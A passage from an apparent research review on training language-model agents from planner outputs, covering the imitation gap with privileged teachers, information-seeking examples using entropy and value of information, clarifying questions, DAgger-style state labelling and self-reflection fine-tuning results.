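An agent that writes thoughts could express the delusion in its text. After a random first move to the right, the continuation that best fits the examples is something like "the key is in the right box, so I will keep going". If the box is empty, the agent sees an observation that appears in no example and contradicts its context. The figure of 5.5 actions assumes that the agent can cope with this.

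Correcting the student's belief would not be enough. If it knows that it has learned nothing from its own move but still copies the average of its teachers, it flips a new coin at every step and needs 9 actions. It would have to stop copying at that point and choose an action suited to its own uncertainty.

### When a better-informed teacher helps

Researchers use such teachers anyway, partly because distilling them takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the hidden information (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025, *To Distill or Decide?*). This sometimes works well. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, take a rule of thumb from robotics that extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. For example, a driving program that sees only camera images can learn from one that has the exact layout of the road, because the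 images show the layout. The key in a closed box doesn't meet this condition, because nothing the student observes shows where it is.

In on-policy self-distillation, one language model serves as both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contains the extra information. According to *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* found that the method works when this information is a rule shared across inputs and fails when it is specific to one input. A planner's path contains both kinds of information. For example, a student can learn from solution paths the rule that a box must be open before the agent can take the key, but the key's position on the right is specific to one task file.

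The best evidence from agents is on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on corrections from a teacher that could see where everything was. They told the teacher to use this information without revealing it. If the mug was on a shelf, for instance, the teacher would advise the student to check places where mugs are common, without naming that shelf. Success on unseen games rose from 65.7% to 91.8%. When they compared teachers, success was 73.1% with one that used little of the hidden information, 91% with one that used a moderate amount and 5.22% with one that used too much.

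A planner is not restrained in this way, and its path goes directly to the shelf. Even so, a student could learn something general from many such paths if mugs are on shelves more often than elsewhere, because the average over teachers then reflects where mugs tend to be. The two-box world is the worst case because the chances are equal.

An informed teacher may help for reasons other than its information, so gains like these need a control. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained models on competition mathematics with teachers that had either the worked solution or only the problem. In the setting with the largest gains, students of the teacher without the solution scored higher at all three model sizes, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters. Choudhury and Sodhi's comparison of teachers partly addresses this concern, because success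 depended strongly on how the teacher used what it knew.

Copying the informed teacher's own text is riskier. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct answers that the model had written with the solution in its prompt. Its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.79 to 20.21. When it was trained instead on 800 correct answers written without the solution, it scored 51.04. In a related test, seeing the solution reduced words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the damage came from the missing doubt. But training on correct examples clearly did harm, and a planner's examples are similar, because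 they are correct and show an agent that never hesitates.

Alternatively, a model can be trained with the path as a hint instead of a text to copy. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used traces that, like plans, contain actions but no reasoning. They trained one model both with and without the trace in its prompt, rewarded it for success, and penalized the hinted version for departing from what the unhinted version would do. On two tool-use benchmarks, this beat the standard method of fine-tuning on full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. However, their traces were probably easier to imitate than a planner's because they came from another language model, which had to gather information for itself.

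Another option is to withhold the information from the teacher. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for human demonstrators in robotics and video games. A classical planner can't work this way because it needs a complete initial state.

### Fine-tuning on plans when nothing is hidden

Much of the work on training language models with plans avoids the imitation gap because the student model is given the same PDDL problem as the planner. Pallagani and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, Plansformer, in 2022. They took a language model pretrained on program code and fine-tuned it on planning problems paired with a planner's solutions.

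Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026). They generated 40,000 problems with plans, 4,000 in each of ten domains, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-fifths of them. The plans came from Probe, a planner that looks for any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same domains, ranging from 100% in two domains to 16% in one about satellites. It solved none of the 500 problems from two domains it had not seen.

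On the new domains, the model mostly wrote correct PDDL and seldom took an action whose preconditions failed. It failed by going in loops or wandering without getting closer to the goal. It could apply rules it had just read, but it had not learned how to choose among the actions they allow.

The model also depended on details that make no difference to a planner. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced all names with arbitrary symbols, in both training and testing, the average fell to 71.4%, and one domain fell from 98% to 0%. When they removed step numbers and brackets from the plans, the average was 72.2%, and block stacking fell from 90% to 4%. The figures for individual domains are unreliable, because each result came from a single training run and block stacking had already gone from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the original data. Reinforcement learning with a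 plan checker scoring the output didn't help with the unseen domains either. A larger model or more than ten training domains might help.

### Random walks compared with plans

If solution paths teach so little about choosing actions in new domains, part of the reason may be which paths were selected. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, compared a planner's solutions with random walks. To turn a random walk into a plan, they let an agent take a few random valid actions and then made its final state the goal. A third dataset used walks that never revisit a state. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of each.

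All three versions solved nearly every new problem of the same size. To test what else they had learned, Emami and colleagues stopped at a random step in a plan and checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. They also tried block-stacking problems with more blocks than in training. The results for block stacking were:

| Training data | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | All valid actions ranked above invalid ones | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
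|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Walks without revisits | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Planner's solutions | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

Random walks were by far the best data for learning which actions are valid. Any valid action may come next in a random walk, so the model has to give all of them some probability. A planner's solution has only one action at each state, and the model learned to give that action nearly all the probability, which left both valid and invalid alternatives near zero. Walks without revisits fell in between because they leave out valid actions that lead back to earlier states.

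Yet the model trained on random walks reached no goals with six or more blocks. Emami and colleagues think it plausible that its training data differed most from the test problems. The walks were only two to five actions long and often doubled back, so they showed little about how to reach a distant goal. With ten blocks, 58% of this model's plans consisted entirely of valid actions, against 10% for the model trained on the planner's solutions. Its plans often followed the rules without reaching the goal, much like those of Belcamino and colleagues' model in a new domain. Training on the planner's solutions worked slightly better than training on walks without revisits, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be chance.

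Despite its low score of 9%, the model trained on solutions had learned something about validity. A simple linear classifier could tell valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly using the model's internal activations, but this information didn't affect the probabilities of actions off the path. A search tree could supply both kinds of data, with valid alternatives from its side branches and direction from its solution path. Emami and colleagues trained on each kind separately, so whether a mixture would combine their strengths is an open question.

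### The first step of a finished path

Another objection concerns how models learn from a finished path. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a star-shaped graph, with several long arms leading out from a centre. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections and one endpoint, and has to write the path from the centre to that endpoint. Only the first step is hard, because choosing the correct arm requires tracing it back from the endpoint.

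During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one. Once it has the first step, it can find every later one by looking up the next connection. It soon learns this shortcut, which predicts almost all of the text, and little training signal remains for learning how to choose the arm. In the experiments, models trained this way chose the arm no better than chance. Writing the path backward solved the problem, because every step from the endpoint is then a simple lookup.

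Frydenlund (2024) replies in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that ordinary next-token training can learn the task in other settings, and that part of the difficulty lies in how the task is represented. Training on the same graph with different endpoints helped. A search tree from A* with h_max could supply such examples with little extra computation, because it already contains a lowest-cost path to every expanded state, and each of those states could serve as the goal of another example. Emami and colleagues' results also count against a strong form of the objection. Their models learned from finished plans by next-token prediction and solved almost all new problems of the same size, which they could not have done if they had chosen the first step at random. Those problems were small, though, and the planner's solutions for block stacking covered only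 500 different goals.

In the star graph, the correct first step follows from the input, and the training method determines whether the model learns to find it. In the two-box world, nothing the student can see determines the correct first step, so the student would still have to guess even with the path written backward or more goals added.

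## Examples of seeking information

An information-seeking example shows an agent finding out something it didn't know. It ends at the discovery, even if that lies off the path to the goal. Annese and colleagues take all the paths in their search trees that lead to an informative state, in which the agent gains knowledge by sensing, moving or handling an object. The agent might see a hidden object or narrow down which of two ties the Director means. Moving counts because a single step can bring a new shelf into view. Once the domain has an ask action, a path can also end with the Director's answer. Annese and colleagues describe informative states in words, without a formula or threshold, so anyone repeating the work has to decide which states count.

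### Finding the informative states

A classical search tree doesn't mark the states where an agent would learn something, because the planner has complete information from the start. In the tree, opening the left box just changes the box from closed to open, much as moving changes the agent's position. To find the states where an agent would learn something, a program has to track what the agent believes along each branch.

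Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If belief b gives probability b(s) to each possible world s, its entropy in bits is

H(b) = − Σ b(s) log₂ b(s).

The starting belief in the two-box world has an entropy of 1 bit, and an agent that is certain of the key's location has an entropy of 0. The program can then work as follows:

1. List every initial state that fits what the agent sees at the start, and give each a probability. In the two-box world these are the two task files, with 1/2 each.
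2. Follow a branch from the root. After each action, work out what the agent would observe in the planner's own task file and in each of the other worlds.
3. Remove the worlds that would have given a different observation, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. If the entropy has fallen, cut the path there and save it, keeping only the facts that the agent has observed.

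If observations can be wrong, step 3 uses Bayes' rule to make some worlds less probable instead of removing them.

When the key is on the right, searching with h = 0 produces a tree that gives two examples. On the branch that moves left and opens the box, the entropy goes from 1 to 1 to 0, which gives a two-action example that ends at an empty box. The branch to the right-hand box gives a three-action example that ends with the key in view. A* with h_max yields only the three-action example, because it never opens the left box. With h = 0, the task file with the key on the left adds two more examples, so the student's training data includes each box both full and empty.

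In these four examples, the agent's first move no longer depends on where the key is, but in half of them the agent goes to the more distant box first. A student that copies them opens a random box first and needs 5.5 actions on average, the same as a student that copies the all-knowing planner. This average holds only if the student knows what to do after finding a box empty, and an example that ends when the agent finds the empty box doesn't show that.

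Step 4 also has a flaw, because entropy can rise when the agent learns something surprising. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers, with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The entropy is 0.57 bits. If the agent opens the first drawer and finds it empty, the other two become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. A program that looks for falls in entropy would discard this path, although the agent has learned a great deal. It's safer to use the expected information gain of an action a, which averages over everything the agent might observe:

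IG(a) = H(b) − Σₒ P(o | b, a) H(bₒ).

Here o is an observation and bₒ is the belief after observing o. Opening the first drawer has an expected gain of 0.57 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.47 bits, so the program would keep the path whatever the agent then finds.

### What a bit is worth

Asking and opening either box all yield exactly 1 bit in the two-box world. Asking costs 1 action, opening the left box costs 2 (move and open) and opening the right box costs 3. Dividing bits by cost puts asking first, but it doesn't show whether asking is worth its price. For that, the program needs the value of information, which for a question is the expected saving from having the answer:

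VoI = C(b) − Σₒ P(o | b) C(bₒ),

where C(b) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from belief b without asking. An agent that doesn't ask does best by trying the left box first, which takes 5 actions on average. An agent that knows the location needs 3.5. The value of knowing is therefore 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 actions, and asking pays only if it costs less than that. At a price of 1 it saves half an action. At a price of 2 it wastes half an action, though it still yields 1 bit.

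The value of knowing the key's location also doesn't always rise and fall with entropy as the belief changes. Let p be the probability that the key is in the left box. Trying the left box first takes 7 − 4p actions on average, trying the right box first takes 4 + 4p, and an agent that knows the location needs 4 − p.

| p | Entropy (bits) | Value of knowing (actions) | Ask at a price of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
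| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.375 | 0.95 | 1.875 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.6 | no |

The answer is most valuable at p = 0.375, where the two boxes are equally good to try first, rather than at p = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain. If asking costs 1, the agent should ask only if p is between 1/5 and 2/3.

Some agents estimate the value of a question before asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that samples a possible intention from its belief about the user, simulates the user's answer, updates the belief and computes the expected reward of acting on it. The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefit of a question against the effort it requires from the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in four domains, including medical diagnosis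 and flight booking. Someone building a dataset could use such estimates to decide which branches of a search tree to keep.

Some facts have no value at all. If a drawer contains either socks or gloves, opening it yields 1 bit and brings the agent no closer to the key. The obvious remedy is to compute entropy only over relevant facts, but it can be hard to say which those are. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, let an optimization solver decide. In their 43 planning tasks, a person or a simulated person holds facts that are missing from the agent's records. The solver computes each fact's regret, which is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds:

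regret = min over plans x of max{loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact}.

If the same plan is optimal whatever the answer, the regret is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. In a task with two vehicles, for example, a 10:00 return deadline for vehicle 1 changes the best plan, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 does not.

Checking whether a fact changes the cost of the best plan isn't enough, because the plan itself may stay the same. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so knowing the price wouldn't help. Facts can also matter only in combination. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides causes no regret on its own, but it causes a regret of 0.141 for an agent that already knows the other missing facts, so a program that tests one fact at a time would miss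 it.

Recent models are poor at distinguishing facts that change the best plan from similar-sounding facts that don't. The four frontier models that Tang and colleagues tested uncovered 39–52% of the first kind and 32–41% of the second. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. Examples that contrast the two kinds of fact might help. A planner could supply them by solving each task with and without a given fact and checking whether the same plan is best both times.

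### When to stop looking

Selecting paths by information gain alone teaches the student model to explore too much, because every example ends with a discovery and none shows an agent deciding that a box isn't worth opening. Each action in the examples needs a penalty, and some examples have to show the agent stopping while it is still uncertain.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a task with an exact rule for stopping. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ, or it can guess and end the game. It should check the most likely box until one box has a probability above γ of containing the prize, then guess that box. With two equally likely boxes, checking one always yields 1 bit of information. If γ is 0.6, the agent should check, because a certain 0.6 is better than an even chance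 of 1. If γ is 0.4, it should guess immediately.

In a test on 100 problems with three boxes, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best policy in 94% of problems when the prompt stated the probabilities and the model could reason before acting. With the same prompt but no reasoning, it did so in 20%. With reasoning but no probabilities, it did so in 23%, unsurprisingly, because the best policy depends on the probabilities. An information-seeking example should probably state the agent's belief and the penalty for looking, and include a thought that compares the two.

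Reinforcement learning didn't remove the need for stated probabilities. In a second task, the model had to load a data file in an unknown format and could test its assumptions first, with a penalty for each test. After reinforcement learning, it always ran a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty. When Ding and colleagues also gave it estimated probabilities for each format, it adapted its testing to the penalty, although the average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

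### Planners that work with beliefs

Instead of adding beliefs to a classical tree afterwards, a researcher can use a planner that searches over beliefs from the start.

| Planner | What it tracks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | the set of worlds that are still possible | a plan that branches on what the agent observes |
| Epistemic | what each agent knows, including what it knows about others' knowledge | a plan that can include asking and telling |
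| POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) | a probability for each possible world | the action with the lowest expected cost for each belief |

A POMDP planner solves the equation

C(b) = min over actions a of [cost(a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) C(bₒ)],

where b now also includes what the agent can see, such as its own position. At the start of the two-box world, asking first has the lowest expected cost, so the planner asks. If asking cost 2, it would go left. Nobody has to write a requirement to ask into the task, and the solution path contains a question exactly when the question is worthwhile. Because this teacher acts only on what the student can also observe, copying it leaves no imitation gap.

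A contingent planner has no probabilities, so it cannot compute an average number of actions. If it minimizes the worst case instead, it compares 7 actions for trying the left box first with 4 plus the number of actions spent asking. It would spend up to 3 actions on an answer that saves 1.5 on average, so a student trained on its examples would learn to ask too readily. An epistemic planner seems the closest match for the Director's household, where the Matcher has to work out what the Director can see.

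All these planners have the drawback that the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. If a key is in one of n boxes, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of boxes that might still contain it. That is 3 sets for two boxes, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty, before counting the agent's positions. A plan that branches on ten yes-or-no observations in a row can have 1,024 endings. The problem is worse for POMDP planners, because probabilities vary continuously, and these planners usually have to settle for approximate solutions. The number of beliefs should be manageable in small practice worlds such as Annese and colleagues' tasks, which mostly involve two candidate objects and a few locations.

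Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025) used a classical planner even for their model of ideal perspective-taking in *PerspAct*. They describe the resulting plans as those of a "theoretically omniscient agent" and allowed questions only in tasks where taking the Director's perspective and moving around couldn't resolve the ambiguity. This leaves much to the judgement of whoever writes the task files. In *PerspAct*, the ideal plan includes a question in the task called Persp, where the Director sees only one of the two candidate objects, but not in the task called Near, where both agents see both. In *Who Sees What?*, which has tasks with the same names, the ideal plan includes a question in Near but not in Persp. A planner that worked with beliefs would calculate whether to ask from the penalties for asking and for taking the wrong object.

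### Learning from an explorer

No experiment described here trained a language model on a belief-space planner's plans. The closest evidence comes from simpler teachers that, like such a planner, choose actions using only what the student can observe.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, used an algorithm for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Their teacher, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest value of

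average reward so far + α √(log t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the agent has tried that option, and α sets how much it explores. The second term is large for options it has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them, so exploration tails off by itself.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, received UCB's choices either as five examples in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Each method's score was its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward. UCB itself scored 90.6% over 16 bandit tasks.

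| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Plain list of past choices and rewards | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28% | 32–35% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 28% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned | 66% | 28% |

Fine-tuning on plain histories worked best, while examples in the prompt helped only when they contained summaries. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with examples than without them. Examples from easy five-option tasks also helped Flash on hard tasks with 20 options, raising its win rate from 34% to 43% when placed in the prompt and to 48% when used for fine-tuning.

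In a film-recommendation version, where the best choice depends on the user, the fine-tuned model reached 29% with plain histories. It reached 89%, close to the corresponding algorithm's 96%, when it was given both terms of the formula already computed at every step and only had to add them and pick the largest total.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared an all-knowing teacher directly with an uncertain one. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, sees which flight the user wanted, and repeats this for five rounds. There are 624 possible users, with different preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The all-knowing teacher always recommends the right flight. The other, the Bayesian Assistant, starts with no information about the user, updates its belief after every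 round and recommends its best guess, which is often wrong early on. The researchers fine-tuned three models on ten conversations per user from each teacher, and measured accuracy after the fifth round:

| Model | Untrained | All-knowing teacher | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant itself reached 81%. Its student models kept their advantage on tasks they hadn't trained on. Gemma's accuracy was 66% against 53% for hotel recommendations and 73% against 61% for web shopping, where the range of possible preferences is too large to build a Bayesian Assistant.

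In principle, a student trained on enough right answers would learn how often each flight is correct given what it has seen so far. But two conversations that look the same can have different right answers, while the Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation in both. This consistency may explain why its students learned more from a limited amount of data.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activations of the Gemma models. They inserted a pattern that represented a preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. The Bayesian teacher's student got this right 77% of the time and the all-knowing teacher's student 52%, close to chance. They also decoded each model's belief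 about the user and calculated recommendations from it exactly. This brought the Bayesian teacher's student only 2 percentage points closer to the Bayesian Assistant's choices, but the all-knowing teacher's student 9 points closer, apparently because it had learned more about the user than it used in its own recommendations.

The flight task is of limited use for information-seeking examples because the user reveals the right answer after every round, whatever the model recommends. The model therefore never has to decide whether information is worth seeking.

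### Learning to ask

Researchers who train models to make that decision have mostly used reinforcement learning. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to interrupt a customer-service agent with questions to the user. The reward for a question is how much the answer raises the log probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. Vague questions receive little reward because the simulated user answers only specific ones. The trained model interrupted 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent's success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without any questions. On airline tasks, which were not in the training data, the gain was 3 points, but there were only 50 such tasks, so this is one or two more successes per run.

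*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends this reward to checking facts in the environment, so one model learns both to ask the user and to check things itself. The two-box agent has the same choice, because it can ask where the key is or open a box.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate what to ask from when to ask. In one of their cases, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The first of two training rewards measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, according to a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. The second adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87% of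 ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests.

The information reward led to too few questions here, whereas selecting branches by information gain would lead to too many. The model probably asked too few because the reward applies only to questions it asks, and it began reinforcement learning without the habit of asking. Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, but afterwards it asked none on the test set, even when requests were ambiguous. Imitation alone may therefore not be enough to teach information-seeking, although the fine-tuning lasted only 84 steps and a longer run might have done better.

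## Examples of single decisions

An information-seeking example ends with a discovery and doesn't show what the agent should do next. A local-decision example can show this, because it can start from any state in the search tree. It gives the state, the available actions and the best one, and explains why that action is better than the others.

To rank the actions at a state, a researcher needs their action values. The value of action a in state s is the cost of taking it plus the cost-to-go from the resulting state s′:

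Q(s, a) = cost(a) + C(s′).

Since Q is a cost, the best action is the one with the lowest Q. Subtracting this lowest value from another action's Q gives the extra cost of taking that action instead.

Suppose the key is in the right box and the agent, now at −1, has just opened the left one and found it empty. Moving right has a Q of 1 + 4 = 5, and asking has a Q of 1 + 5 = 6, so the recommended action is to move right. The contrast is easy to write because the key must be in the other box, so asking would add an action without giving the agent new information. Goal-directed examples never show this kind of recovery.

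The planner's log has exact costs-to-go only for the solution path, so the remaining Q values take more computation. In a small world, a single search can compute all of them. *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation* (2017) describes a planner that runs Dijkstra's algorithm (A* with h = 0) backward from the goal and stores the cost-to-go of every state in a table. The two-box world on a four-position line has only 16 states before the agent holds the key, so this search would take almost no time.

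### Labelling the states a student reaches

Researchers were labelling states off the expert's path long before there were language-model agents. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a student on the expert's own paths.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
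3. Get the expert's action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain the student and return to step 2.

A student can do much better on long tasks if it is accurate in the states it reaches itself, not just in those on the expert's paths. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost of at most 1. If the student makes a mistake with probability ε in the states on the expert's paths, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because an early mistake can leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task. If its error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost-to-go. With T = 50, ε = 1% and u = 2, the limits are 25 and 1.

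In one experiment by Ross and colleagues, the expert was a planner that played Super Mario Bros. with full access to the game's internal state, while the student had only features of the screen image. A student trained on the planner's games often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so its games contained no examples of standing right next to an obstacle, and training on more of the planner's games didn't help. With DAgger, the student learned to get unstuck. After 20 rounds, it covered a distance of about 3,000 units per level, out of a possible 4,200 or so.

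DAgger also adds data, which could explain some of its advantage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) controls for the amount of data. The student retrieved the object in 66.7% of test scenes when trained with 26,373 labels on states from the teacher's paths, and in 87.8% when trained with the same number of labels on states it had reached itself. Increasing the labels on the teacher's states to 111,555 raised success to only 78.8%.

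The method also works for language-model agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software bugs, with a larger coding model as the teacher. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acted, chosen at random, and the teacher supplied a label either way. The teacher acted less often as training went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% for one fine-tuned on the teacher's successful trajectories. The comparison is informative because both students started from the same model, though both scores are far below what the best models now achieve.

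*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger makes the teacher correct every action immediately, although many actions turn out to be right or wrong only later. The teacher may also be mistaken. These problems are serious when the teacher is a language model but matter less when it is a planner, because Q includes all later costs and is exact within the formal model.

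Labelling a search tree isn't quite the same as DAgger, because the student's mistakes may lead to states the planner never explored, such as the left box when the key is on the right. In a practice world, the researcher can fix this by letting the student act and running the planner from the states it reaches.

### When the planner's best action is the student's worst

The main danger of local-decision examples is that Q depends on what the agent knows. At the start of the two-box world, the three possible first actions have these values:

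| First action | Planner, key on the right | Planner, key on the left | Average of the planner's values | Agent that doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Ask | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Move left | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Each value is for taking the first action and then acting as well as possible. For the agent that doesn't know, this means opening the box after stepping left, but asking after stepping right.

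When the key is on the right, the planner's best action is moving right, which is the worst choice for the student. An annotator model could easily justify it by saying that the key is in the right box, so moving right makes progress, while asking wastes an action and moving left leads away from the goal. All of this is true in the planner's task file, but a student that learns from it will set off without knowing where to go. Adding examples from the other task file doesn't help, because asking comes second there too. These examples give the student reasons not to ask, while a goal-directed example only leaves out the question.

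Averaging the planner's values over the two worlds also gives no reason to prefer asking, since all three actions come to 4.5. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) relates imitation of an all-knowing teacher to a "hallucinating oracle", which keeps a probability for each possible world and picks the best action at every step. If this oracle averages the planner's values, it undervalues information because the average treats the agent as if it will know where the key is after any first action. If asking cost 1.2, the average would favour moving (4.5 against 4.7), although asking would still be better for the real agent (4.7 against 5).

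The correct labels come from the values in the last column of the table, which a POMDP planner already computes to choose an action. An alternative that takes less computation is to keep an example only if the same action is best in every world that fits what the agent has observed. This rule would discard the example at the start and keep the one at the empty left box.

The rule can fail when the agent can get information in only one place. Suppose both boxes are behind the same door and the agent can ask only before it goes through. The planner's best first action is to go through the door, wherever the key is, but the agent may do better to ask first.

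### Fine-tuning on contrasts

The closest fine-tuning test of local-decision examples is the early-experience study by Zhang and colleagues. Its experts were not always planners. Two of the eight environments came with optimal solutions, two had successful but possibly suboptimal demonstrations by people or models, and language models helped produce the demonstrations for the other four. The main method, self-reflection, works as follows:

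1. Take a state from a demonstration and have the model propose alternatives to the expert's action.
2. Carry out the expert's action and each alternative in the environment, and record the resulting states.
3. Show all the actions and results to the same model, and have it write a thought explaining why the expert's action is better.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce the thought and the expert's action from the original state, and mix in the ordinary demonstrations.

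If c is the thought, the loss for these examples is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(c, a | s).

In a shopping task with a $20 budget, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model proposes a $30 red one. The reason given in the thought, that the red shirt is over budget, also applies to other purchases.

A second method, implicit world modelling, uses the same kind of data without written thoughts. The model first learns to predict the state that each action leads to, and then trains on the expert's actions as usual. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, were:

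| Environment | Task | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | laboratory experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | itineraries | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | using software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | answering questions by searching | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
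| WebShop | online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | using websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, which is scored by overlap with the correct answer. Both methods beat imitation in every environment with all three models. The gains from self-reflection ranged from 0.6 to 15 points and were largest in travel planning, where a plan must satisfy many constraints at once.

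Self-reflection and world modelling also beat imitation on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% after imitation, 72.7% after self-reflection and 78.1% after world modelling. In WebShop, both methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. When Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the models that had started with self-reflection or world modelling still did better than those that had started with imitation.

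World modelling improved steadily with more alternatives at each state, but self-reflection worked best with two to four. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons: a larger set sometimes includes other actions that lead to success, which weakens the contrast, and current models have trouble comparing many outcomes at once. A planner could remove the first problem by leaving out alternatives whose Q equals that of the best action.

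### What the controls show about the explanations

The controls, run on the same 8-billion-parameter model, help to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing outcomes:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 80.5 | 47.3 |
| Imitation, with longer reasoning forced at test time | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| Explanations written without alternatives or outcomes | 74.2 | 25.0 |
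| Preference training (DPO) | 82.8 | 53.1 |
| Self-reflection | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| World modelling | 85.9 | 58.6 |

Explanations written without seeing outcomes were worse than no explanations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model inventing facts when it had to justify the expert's action without evidence, and then learning from those justifications. In self-reflection the model sees both the alternatives and their results, but here it saw neither, so the control doesn't show whether naming the alternatives alone would help.

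Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour one response over another without an explanation. With the expert's action as the preferred response, it beat imitation but not self-reflection. Training collapsed within tens of steps in both environments, and the scores in the table come from the best checkpoints before the collapse.

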